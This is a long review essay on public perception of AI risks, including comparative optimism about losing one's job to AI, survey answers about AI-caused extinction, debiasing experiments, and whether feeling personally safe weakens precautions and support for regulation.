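Some people who tell pollsters that AI may cause "human extinction" may therefore be imagining a disaster with a few survivors. A useful survey would ask how many people would still be alive a year later, and whether respondents expect to be among them. If people on average gave themselves a 30% chance of surviving an event they thought would kill 90% of the population, they would be too optimistic as a group by their own figures. If they gave themselves any chance of surviving an event they thought would kill everyone, they would have misunderstood the question or contradicted themselves.

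People can also worry about experiencing a disaster they don't expect. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war* reports that in autumn 2025, 46% of Americans thought the country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, but 65% were concerned about personally experiencing one. At least 19% were therefore worried for themselves about a war they did not call likely, so people do not always feel personally safe from a shared disaster.

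### Believing it and carrying on

The remaining possibility is that people believe AI could end humanity but do not apply the belief to themselves. Jain's poll offers some evidence for this. In it, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% said extinction was likely without naming AI as a top issue.

Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and considered AI a top issue, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% or 6% considered AI a top issue. Allowing for rounding, people who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

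Voters may also have ranked extinction low because they think it is centuries away, because they think no politician can prevent it, or because they have more urgent problems, such as paying the rent. But some of the 27% may have been expressing unease about AI rather than a settled belief. If people's actions show whether an answer is a belief, as Jefferson and colleagues argued, an answer that affects so little else may barely count as one.

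Psychologists noticed a similar pattern during the Cold War. Susan Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) reviewed research on what ordinary adults believed, felt and did about nuclear war. People expected such a war to be horrific, but they showed relatively little emotion and took little action. Many Americans had told Gallup that they would probably not survive, so ignorance of the personal danger cannot fully explain this. People may have thought war unlikely or felt helpless to prevent it. They may also have avoided the subject because thinking about one's own death is unpleasant. Avoiding it could satisfy the wish to feel safe without requiring a false estimate of the risk.

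The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed several further reasons in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a chapter that applies psychological research to disasters that could affect all of humanity. One is scope neglect, which means that people's concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims. In an experiment he describes, people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern for people works the same way, the deaths of eight billion people will not feel much worse than the deaths of eight thousand.

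Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have shown scope neglect when they rated the impact of AI's existential risks about the same as that of its immediate harms. Human extinction would end every job and every fair decision, so its impact should be much greater. The ten-point scale may have hidden part of the difference, because anyone who gave misinformation a 9 could rate extinction only one point higher. But this limit would explain why the averages were so close only if most people gave nearly everything a very high rating.

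Yudkowsky also discusses availability, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains tend to prepare for floods like those they have experienced and not for larger ones. Extinction is an extreme case because nobody can ever remember one. Weinstein's respondents in New Jersey tended to think they were safe from a problem if they hadn't had it yet. Everyone alive has avoided extinction so far, but that would be true however dangerous the past had been, so it is weak evidence of safety.

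The chapter suggests that people switch to a different way of thinking when a disaster is large enough. Yudkowsky observes that people who would never hurt a child may respond to talk of extinction by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. They seem to treat extinction as a philosophical idea or the plot of a novel, and to forget that it would kill the children they know. This describes well how people fail to connect extinction with the people it would kill, but Yudkowsky observed it in conversations and did not test it in an experiment. The experiments he cites on other biases mostly concern smaller matters, such as birds and floods, so he has to assume that the same biases apply to extinction.

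A study of pronouns comes closer to testing the connection. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception of AI Threat* (2025) reports that people see AI as more threatening when the pronoun is "we" than when it is "I". It suggests that the reason is "scope expansion", presumably meaning that "we" leads people to consider a wider range of possible victims. For most of AI's harms, this difference would be reasonable. For example, AI is more likely to put at least one of us out of work than to put me out of work.

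Extinction should be different, since "we will all die" includes "I will die". If people still found extinction within their own lifetime more likely when they thought of "we" than of "I", that would be evidence that they had not connected everyone's death with their own. The pronoun study concerns the threat from AI in general, so it cannot settle this, but it does suggest a cheap experiment. One group would estimate the chance that AI kills us all by 2040, and another would estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, "including you", by the same year.

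Experience with AI also affects how people judge humanity's prospects. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, people who had used ChatGPT for a few tasks were less likely than others to consider AI a serious threat to humanity. But *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, a study of 170 people, found that reading about social networks where AI agents talk to one another without humans made people more likely to see AI as an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily.

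The ChatGPT result fits poorly with Tyler and Cook's hypothesis that direct experience mainly affects how people judge their own risk. Nobody has experienced extinction, so people may use whatever they know about AI to judge the risk both to themselves and to humanity. That would help them connect the two risks, but it could also falsely reassure them. A good experience with ChatGPT is some evidence about what today's chatbots do for their users, but very little evidence about whether a far more capable system could kill everyone.

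## Whether warnings or reflection close the gap

The three explanations imply different remedies. If people underrate their own risk, the gap should close when they think harder about what could happen to them. If the gap comes from the questionnaire, a better question should remove it without changing anybody's mind. And if people know their own circumstances well but learn about the rest of the country from the news, they need facts about their own case. General warnings could then widen the gap, because they would mainly make society's prospects look worse.

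### Teaching people the risk factors

*Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (Weinstein and Klein, 2002, first published in 1995) describes failed attempts to make people less optimistic about their health by presenting information about risk factors in several ways. Some earlier researchers had got people to take more precautions by telling them how susceptible they were, but others had failed to change people's sense of risk, or had changed it too little to affect what they did. *Are Comparative Risk Judgments Consistent Across Time and Events?* (Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega, 2003) cites Weinstein and Klein's interventions as evidence of how resistant the bias is to change.

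One reason may be that people can accept a risk factor and still feel safer than others who have it. Smokers know they are more likely than non-smokers to get smoking-related illnesses, but they tend to rate their own risk below that of other smokers. Sunbathers and people who have unprotected sex also tend to rate their own risk below that of peers who do the same. A tax clerk who learns that software can do most tax work might agree that her occupation is exposed and still expect to keep her job longer than the rest of her team.

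Shepperd and colleagues also suggest that people may follow a quick rule, placing their own risk a set distance below what they take the average risk to be. If so, a warning could increase worry without closing the gap. For example, if a warning raised a worker's estimate of her average colleague's risk from 30% to 40%, her estimate of her own risk would rise from 20% to 30%, and the gap would still be 10 points.

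Weinstein had more success when he gave people information about others. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* describes his 1983 study, in which participants listed the factors that affected their own risk and some then saw lists that other people had written. As in his 1980 study, those who saw the other lists were less optimistic. This fits his suspicion that people forget other people's advantages.

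### Listing reasons for being at risk

*3–6-9 “Threatened-Me” Rule* (Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments with 1,330 participants in total. Some participants thought of reasons why they might be more likely than others to catch COVID-19, and some thought of reasons why they might be less likely. Thinking of reasons for being at higher risk eliminated the gap in both experiments, while thinking of reasons for being at lower risk made no difference.

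If participants had only been guessing which answer the researchers wanted, reasons for being safer should have widened the gap. It stayed the same, which suggests that people already had those reasons in mind and had overlooked reasons they might be at greater risk. This fits Weinstein's original suspicion and is the best evidence so far that reflection can undo comparative optimism.

A smaller gap doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate. Imagine five programmers who work from home and each have a 4% risk of infection, and five nurses who each have a 12% risk. Everyone knows that the average is 8%. The programmers judge their own risk correctly, but the nurses put theirs at 8%, so the ten people's estimates for themselves average 6%, which is 2 points below the true average. Suppose that listing reasons for being at risk makes all ten add 2 points to their estimates. The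 programmers then say 6% and the nurses say 10%, which closes the gap. The total error is the same, because five people were wrong by 4 points before the exercise and all ten are wrong by 2 points after it.

If the exercise corrects a belief, the nurses should change their estimates more than the programmers, and the change should still be there a week later. If it only brings a few alarming thoughts to mind, both groups should change their estimates by about the same amount and then gradually return to their original ones. An average gap of zero could occur in either case.

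The same research group's other attempts to direct people's attention to others had contradictory results. *Exposing People to Others Not Following Recommendations Reduces Unrealistic Optimism* (Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues, 2023) reports that people became less optimistic in one experiment after reading about others who followed the COVID-19 rules, and in another after watching a video of others who broke them. The researchers think the results differed because reading takes more effort than watching. In a further experiment, they mimicked participants, expecting this to turn participants' attention to others and reduce the bias, but the bias increased.

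They ran their own experiment at a university in autumn 2020. While sixty participants waited outside a laboratory, the experimenter told three new arrivals to disinfect their hands, and the three either obeyed or ignored the instruction. Participants who saw them obey then gave their own chance of infection a mean rating of 7.35 and an average friend's 8.27. Among those who saw them ignore the instruction, the gap was only about 0.3 points.

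The paper's title describes this as a reduction in optimism, but the difference between the two gaps could well be due to chance. People who had watched others break the rule also rated infection as less likely overall (6.4 compared with 7.8), although being around careless people should have made it seem more likely.

### Asking a different question

Researchers can shrink the gap by changing whom people compare themselves with, without giving them information or asking them to reflect. According to *Optimistic bias*, a review from the US National Cancer Institute, people are more likely to show the bias when they compare themselves with "the average person" than with a friend or even a person chosen at random.

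People's estimates for their friends could be accurate, because most people's friends live much as they do. Their estimates for a random person are harder to defend. In the earlier example of 100 workers whose average risk of losing their job was 14%, a randomly chosen worker's risk is also 14%. People who give different answers for the average worker and a random one are picturing different people, and they are wrong about what others are like.

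This supports the view that part of the gap depends on the measure. Harris and colleagues gave people the same information whether they were judging themselves or someone else, and found no optimism to reduce. But a better question only measures the gap more accurately. A worker who underestimates how much of her job software can do will still underestimate it, however carefully a pollster words the comparison.

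### After the earthquake

Living through a disaster gives people information about themselves that is hard to ignore. The clearest case comes from Marie Helweg-Larsen's students in Los Angeles. For about four months after the Northridge earthquake of January 1994, they rated their earthquake risk no lower than other people's. The students compared their own chances of ten misfortunes with those of the typical student of their sex, in four rounds in class during the first seven weeks and four more by telephone, the last 17 to 19 weeks after the earthquake. Shepperd and colleagues later reanalysed her data.

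Helweg-Larsen began the study a week after the earthquake, so nobody knows how optimistic these students were before it. People tend to be less optimistic about hazards they cannot control, and students who grew up in California may never have believed they were safer from earthquakes than their neighbours. The number of participants also fell from 100 in the first round to 24 in the last, so the evidence for the later months is limited.

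Other findings do suggest that experience matters. Tornado victims are less optimistic about future tornadoes than people who have not been through one, although some victims may live where tornadoes are more common. Shepperd and colleagues conclude from their two studies that experience first unsettles how people compare their own risk with others' and then makes those comparisons more stable. That would explain why the Los Angeles students did not become optimistic about earthquakes again. But the Polish students' pessimism after Chernobyl faded within weeks, and people questioned three months after the 1989 California earthquake were again optimistic about natural disasters in general.

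The Los Angeles students did not apply any lesson from the earthquake to other dangers. In all eight rounds they remained optimistic about the other nine misfortunes, including serious injury in a fire or flood. If people respond to AI the same way, a copywriter who loses a contract to a chatbot may stop thinking her job is safer than her colleagues' jobs but still feel sure that a cloned voice could never fool her.

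People also become less optimistic when they are about to find out whether they were right. In a 1998 experiment, participants estimated their risk of having a serious medical condition twice, first when they expected their test results at a later date and then when they expected them within moments. They showed less comparative optimism the second time. Most people never reach a point where they are about to learn how AI will affect them. An employer may announce redundancies on a fixed day, but when hiring declines slowly, there is no set date when workers find out whether it has affected them.

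Everyday experience of AI seems to have smaller and less consistent effects than disasters. Ford found that heavy users were more likely than light users to extend their concern about workers generally to themselves. A more recent survey found that workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid of it, even compared with people in the same group of occupations.

In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT for half an hour may have reassured women but not men. Among women, 13% of those who worked without ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 7% of those who used it. Among men, the figures were 8% without it and 10% with it.

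### Telling people that AI is coming soon

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether Americans would take AI's threat to jobs more seriously if they expected it sooner. They drew on construal level theory, which deals with how people's sense of distance in time affects their judgement of risks. They randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups, according to *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced. Three groups read forecasts of job losses from "transformative AI", each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth was a control group.

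In the forecasts, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers as varied as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's jobs would be automated. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss than forecasts with later ones. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast in Menon and Zhang's study were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining did not change. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who had read about rapid progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but the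 particular date did not meaningfully alter when they thought job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn".

When the forecasts were analyzed separately, only the one for 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. That is odd if people were thinking of their own jobs, since anyone over 30 at the time will be past 65 by then. Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have been more believable. If so, some people whose worry didn't increase had reasonable doubts about the forecast they read. Those who dismissed the 2026 forecast have been right so far, since payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread job losses. The 2060 result could also be a fluke, because each group had only about 600 people and the dates had no clear effect overall.

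These estimates moved too little to suggest that a warning can close much of the gap. In another survey experiment, a story about automation made Americans more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own occupations, which suggests that warnings can even widen the gap. Tyler and Cook's hypothesis predicts this, because a story about other workers is news about society. Reassuring news could narrow the gap for the same reason. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people a summary of research that reduced their concern about the labour market. Someone who had worried mainly about other people could therefore end up with a smaller gap without worrying more about herself.

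### Telling people about their own job

If the gap comes from a lack of information, workers need a forecast for their own job. Weinstein (1987) noted that people seldom receive personalised information about their susceptibility and have to infer it from other things. Respondents to his New Jersey survey did not infer it very well, since their judgements of their own risk bore no consistent relation to their objective risk factors.

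Personalised figures change some beliefs about automation. The German workers who learned how much of their own occupation machines could do raised their estimates for their own jobs by 5 points, closing a fifth of the gap to the expert figure. Zhang had tried both general and job-specific information in earlier experiments. Haslberger and colleagues report that this information changed people's factual beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) also quotes Zhang as saying that raising awareness did not increase support for preparing workers.

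Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and the workers changed their minds about how much tax and government support they wanted. This conflicts with the earlier results on policy, but both sets of results suggest that people take in a figure about their own occupation.

*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a newer experiment on the programme of an April 2026 conference, corrects people's beliefs about how likely their own jobs are to be automated, and measures their economic anxiety and support for policies. The conference summary states this aim but reports no findings.

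Even an accurate risk figure for an occupation may leave people feeling safer than their colleagues, because it applies to their colleagues too. Suppose a paralegal puts her own risk of losing her job at 5% and the average paralegal's at 15%, then learns that the true average is 30%. If she still thinks she is a third as likely as the average paralegal to lose her job, she will raise her own estimate to 10%. She now sees more danger to herself, but the gap between the two estimates has grown from 10 percentage points to 20. To find out whether she is safer than average, she would need to know how her tasks differ from those of other paralegals.

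## Whether feeling personally safe weakens precaution and support for regulation

People who expect AI to harm others more than themselves might feel too safe to prepare or ask for protection. A bookkeeper who expects AI to replace other people's work, for example, might see no need to learn a new skill or vote for a candidate who promises to protect bookkeepers. But she might instead support that candidate because she thinks other people are in danger. The third-person effect would lead her to favour rules that protect people she considers easier to harm. She might also vote on the state of the country rather than her own prospects, which political scientists call sociotropic voting.

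These predictions conflict only about political action. Someone who worries about AI harming strangers may sign a petition, but that worry gives her no reason to retrain or to agree on a family password against voice-cloning fraud. If feeling safe weakens any kind of action, it should weaken private precautions like these.

### Precautions against disease

Psychologists have published hundreds of studies of unrealistic optimism, but Shepperd, Pogge and Howell point out in *Assessing the consequences of unrealistic optimism* that few examine its consequences. Most of the evidence concerns health, and much of it supports the first prediction. *Are smokers scared by COVID-19 risk?* cites research in which smokers who were optimistic about avoiding lung cancer were less likely to plan to quit. Izydorczak, Dolinski and colleagues (2023), in *Do unbiased people act more rationally?*, cite a study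 in which college students who were comparatively optimistic about alcohol problems were more likely to have them later. Among the Polish students questioned after Chernobyl, the pessimists were more likely to protect themselves.

*Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* describes surveys of 12,378 people in France, Italy, Switzerland and the UK during the first wave of the pandemic. People who rated their own risk of infection below that of others in their country were less likely than other respondents to wear a mask, use hand gel, avoid touching their mouth and nose, or keep away from people who looked ill. They washed their hands and avoided public transport about as often as other respondents did.

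By the peak of that wave, participants in general were not underestimating their own risk. Their median estimate was a 10–20% chance of catching the virus in the coming weeks, when about 5% of people in France, Italy and Switzerland and 15% in the UK had caught it so far. But they thought other people's risk was far higher. Some who felt comparatively safe may have skipped masks because they thought the danger was mainly to other people. Others may have lived in villages with few infections and had less need of a mask. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, education and country, but not for how many people each participant met.

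Willingness to be vaccinated followed a different pattern. Izydorczak and colleagues combined six of their own studies from summer 2020, in which 2,409 participants rated from 1 to 11 how likely they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine once one became available. The average was 7.4 among people who rated their own risk as higher than other people's, 7.0 among those who rated it as lower, and 6.4 among those who rated it as the same. The first two groups did not differ significantly, but the third was less willing than either.

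People who saw no difference between their own risk and other people's were less willing to be vaccinated than the optimists, which is the opposite of what we would expect if feeling safer than others discouraged vaccination. The differences were small, and participants were predicting their response to a vaccine that did not yet exist, but two follow-up studies found the same pattern. Izydorczak and colleagues found no sign that the people who saw no difference thought infection less likely or had rushed through the questions. These people gave more middling answers when comparing the dangers of the vaccine and the disease, so many of them may have been undecided.

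### When a precaution makes people feel safe

A survey taken at a single time is hard to interpret because precautions also make people feel safer. Someone who has fitted a smoke alarm has good reason to rate her risk from fire below her neighbours'. A pollster who asked about both alarms and risk would find that people with alarms felt safer, and might wrongly conclude that feeling safe leads people to buy alarms.

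Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, studied whether feeling at risk led people to get vaccinated against Lyme disease, which ticks spread. In spring 1999, soon after the vaccine became available, they interviewed unvaccinated homeowners in three counties of the north-eastern US where the disease was common. They asked the homeowners whether they were likely to get Lyme disease without the vaccine, and interviewed 745 of them again about 18 months later. Of those who had called infection likely, 10% had since had at least one injection, compared with 2% of those who had called it unlikely. Feeling at risk therefore seems to have encouraged vaccination.

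The second interviews alone would have suggested the opposite, that people who felt safe were more likely to have been vaccinated. By then, 22% of the vaccinated people thought they were likely to get the disease, compared with 40% of the others. These shares imply that about 8% of those who now felt safe had been vaccinated, compared with less than 4% of those who felt at risk. The vaccine had made people feel safer, reasonably, since it was about 80% effective. Only 46 people in the study were vaccinated, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

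The wording of the question can cause similar confusion. Two women may both say their risk is low, one because she plans to use tick repellent and the other because she doesn't know there are ticks nearby. Brewer and colleagues recommend asking people what their risk would be if they changed nothing. The usual poll questions about AI and jobs don't include this condition, so a programmer who says she isn't worried may be counting on a training course she has already booked.

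Johnson and Kim, in *Cross-temporal relations of conditional risk perception measures with protective actions against COVID-19*, surveyed American adults six times between February 2020 and April 2021, starting with 2,004 people. People who saw a higher risk generally took more precautions by the next survey, though this link was less consistent in the first months of the pandemic. People who took precautions later rated the risk as higher, whereas the Lyme vaccine had reassured people. Johnson and Kim think people may have doubted that the precautions worked. Workers who learn new skills to protect themselves from AI could react in the same way, since nobody can promise them that a particular skill will still be valuable in five years.

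Experiments avoid this problem by raising some people's sense of risk and then measuring their intentions and behavior. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) combines the results of many such experiments. On average, intentions to take precautions rose by 0.31 standard deviations and actual precautions by 0.23. These effects are modest, and they come only from experiments that succeeded in making people feel more at risk. Many warnings don't succeed in this, as with Weinstein and Klein's failed attempts to make people less optimistic.

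Most of this research is about how high people think their own risk is, rather than how it compares with other people's. People who only exaggerate the danger to others still have reason to protect themselves. The first prediction therefore holds fairly well for private precautions when people think their own risk is low. There is weaker evidence that seeing their risk as lower than other people's is enough to make people careless, and the vaccine studies don't fit that idea.

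### Retraining

Learning new skills is the closest thing to a vaccine against losing a job to AI. In spring 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54, all working or looking for work, how likely they were to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. About 18% saw no risk at all, while 38% put it above 50%. Most of these workers did not feel invulnerable, although some people say 50% when they have no idea.

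Workers who feared automation more were also much more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. To test whether the fear was the cause, Golin and Rauh showed about half of the participants an average risk for their occupation next to their own estimate. These averages came from other workers' guesses in a 2020 survey, although some participants read that the figures came from expert economists. The experiment could therefore change how people saw their risk, but not necessarily make their estimates more accurate. About 55% of those who saw a figure had given a lower estimate themselves.

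This bad news did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, even when the figure was at least 50 points above their own estimate. In that group, it did raise the stated chance of joining or staying in a union by about 9 percentage points. So the link between fear and plans to retrain may have another cause. For instance, people who already dislike their trade may both expect it to disappear and want to leave it. It is also possible that seeing one number is too little to make people plan to retrain, even though it was enough to change their views on unions.

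In the German experiment by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, by contrast, workers who learned how much of their occupation machines could do became more willing to take further training, by about 5 percentage points in highly automatable occupations. The results may differ because the workers were told different things. A German clerk who learned that machines could do most of her tasks had a reason to learn others, whereas an American clerk who learned that she would probably lose her job may have doubted that a course would save it. Both experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, which is weaker evidence than enrolment. Making workers feel less safe therefore won't reliably make them retrain, and they probably also need to believe that retraining would help.

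### Rules and lessons for other people

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. On average, participants thought they would benefit from it more than others would, and that they were more capable than others of using it critically, ethically and efficiently. The more capable they thought they were compared with others, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported literacy programmes that teach people how to use it. Those who saw a wider gap in expected benefits also tended to support literacy programmes more.

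This would make sense if confident users see regulation as a limit on themselves and lessons as help for other people. A rule that stopped ChatGPT from giving medical advice would restrict careful and careless users alike, but an optional course on checking its answers would barely affect a careful user. So the first prediction fits these people's views on regulation, and the second fits their views on education.

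The gap in perceived ability depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not how much they actually knew, so some of the confidence was probably unjustified. But Chung and colleagues measured everything in one survey, which makes the cause unclear. For example, technology enthusiasts may both consider themselves skilled and dislike government rules. The gaps also concerned skill and benefit rather than danger, so the result may not apply to people who merely think their own job is safe.

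### Fear for oneself and fear for the country

Golin and Rauh's experiment shows that fear for oneself can change political views. Workers who saw a risk figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate about 4 percentage points higher than workers who saw no figure, and a much larger universal basic income. Their overall support for redistribution rose by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 among workers who received milder bad news.

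Learning that their job was safer than they had feared had no systematic effect on workers' support for redistribution through higher taxes and benefits. It did make them less supportive of two programmes, government-funded training for adults and income support for the poor. Very good news lowered combined support for these by 0.25 standard deviations, and very bad news raised it by 0.29. Very bad news did not, however, increase workers' own intention to take this kind of training.

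Bad news also seems to have discouraged voting. Workers were about 5 points more likely to say they wouldn't vote at the next election for every 100 points by which the figure exceeded their own estimate. Fear might therefore lead people to support redistribution but not vote for it. It doesn't always change views on policy either, since Menon and Zhang's forecasts of AI progress didn't affect which policies people wanted.

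The experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people also want protection for the country's sake. It included 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, surveyed in October and November 2024. One group read a statement from a fictitious politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Other groups read an optimistic statement promising to promote the technology or a balanced one promising both, and a control group read nothing.

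In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants later estimated their own chance of losing their job to AI or automation within five years, and these estimates did not differ significantly by which statement they had read. If anything, those who had read any statement were slightly more optimistic about their own jobs.

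The pessimistic statement is therefore very unlikely to have increased demand for intervention by making people fear for themselves. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the concern is sociotropic (about society rather than oneself), as the second prediction implies. However, when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

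Self-interest can affect support for regulation alongside concern for the country. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People can evidently want government protection without feeling at risk themselves, but feeling at risk can make them want it more. Feeling personally safe therefore weakens support for regulation less than the first prediction implies.

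### From agreement to action

Agreeing that politicians should act on AI takes little effort. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

Voters rank AI much lower when they weigh it against other issues. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reported in May 2026 that AI was still not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important. It also cites an April Fox News poll that asked people to name the most important issue in their own words. The pollsters had no category for AI and put 1% of answers under "other", so at most 1% of people named AI.

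Battiston and colleagues also compared what people said they would do with what they did. They let participants choose among three Change.org petitions, one pessimistic about AI, one optimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one. At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to the petition they had chosen, and signatures amounted to about 3% of the sample.

| What people said or did | Where and when | Source | Share |
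|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | US, 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% |
| Politicians should intervene on AI and automation | US, Germany and Italy, 2024 | Battiston and colleagues, control group | 64% |
| They would sign a petition on the subject | US, Germany and Italy, 2024 | Battiston and colleagues, whole sample | 43% |
| AI is one of their top two issues | US, 2026 | Jain | 6% |
| They signed the petition | US, Germany and Italy, 2024 | Battiston and colleagues, whole sample | About 3% |
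| AI is the country's most important issue | US, April 2026 | *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* | At most 1% |

Only about one in 14 of the people who said they would sign a petition did. Many of the rest may have cared about AI but been put off because the link came at the end of a long questionnaire and signatures were public. Not every signature was a call for protection, since the balanced petition received 52% of signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

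Feeling safe could explain why so few people signed, but Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to individual answers, so they could not tell whether the people who signed were the ones who feared for their own jobs. Their results do show that support for intervention can change without a matching change in willingness to act. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by about 3 points, even though the balanced one also raised demand for intervention.

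*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters rank AI low among their concerns because it hasn't yet affected their job prospects. It predicts a political backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people blame AI, though it describes the threshold as arbitrary. If this is right, feeling safe affects people's priorities more than their opinions. They may agree that AI needs regulation but care more about problems that already affect them, such as the price of food.

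A sense of personal safety can't fully explain why voters rank AI low as an issue. In Jain's poll, even voters who expected AI to cause human extinction seldom called it a top issue. Another reason may be that politicians offer few distinct positions on AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms in Europe or the US. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Americans of both parties support regulation in general terms, but Democrats favour more intervention than Republicans on more specific questions.

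Voters can respond to job losses without losing their own jobs. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that votes swing much more after economic fluctuations than the number of people directly affected could explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg have proposed that people judge the national economy partly from the fortunes of people like themselves, including friends and neighbours. A copywriter with a secure job might therefore change her vote after several of her friends lose theirs. She would still see less risk to herself than to others, but she would know about the risk to others from her friends' experience, not just from reading about it.

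So far, the clearest effect of AI on American voting has been through the jobs it created. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured demand for AI-related workers as the number of such vacancies per unemployed person. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points relative to other counties. They attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and partly to educated, left-leaning workers who moved in for the new jobs.

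These voters seem to have responded to the local economy rather than to AI itself, since how often people searched for information about AI did not explain the result. This supports the idea that people vote on local conditions, but it can't show how they would vote if AI were destroying jobs in their county instead of creating them.

By May 2026, opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, had become more insistent, and some politicians were calling for a halt to construction. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who thinks the opposition is more about residents not wanting such buildings near their homes than about AI. If he is right, some of the most active opponents are defending their own neighbourhood, as the first prediction implies, and their campaigns are weak evidence of how much they fear AI.
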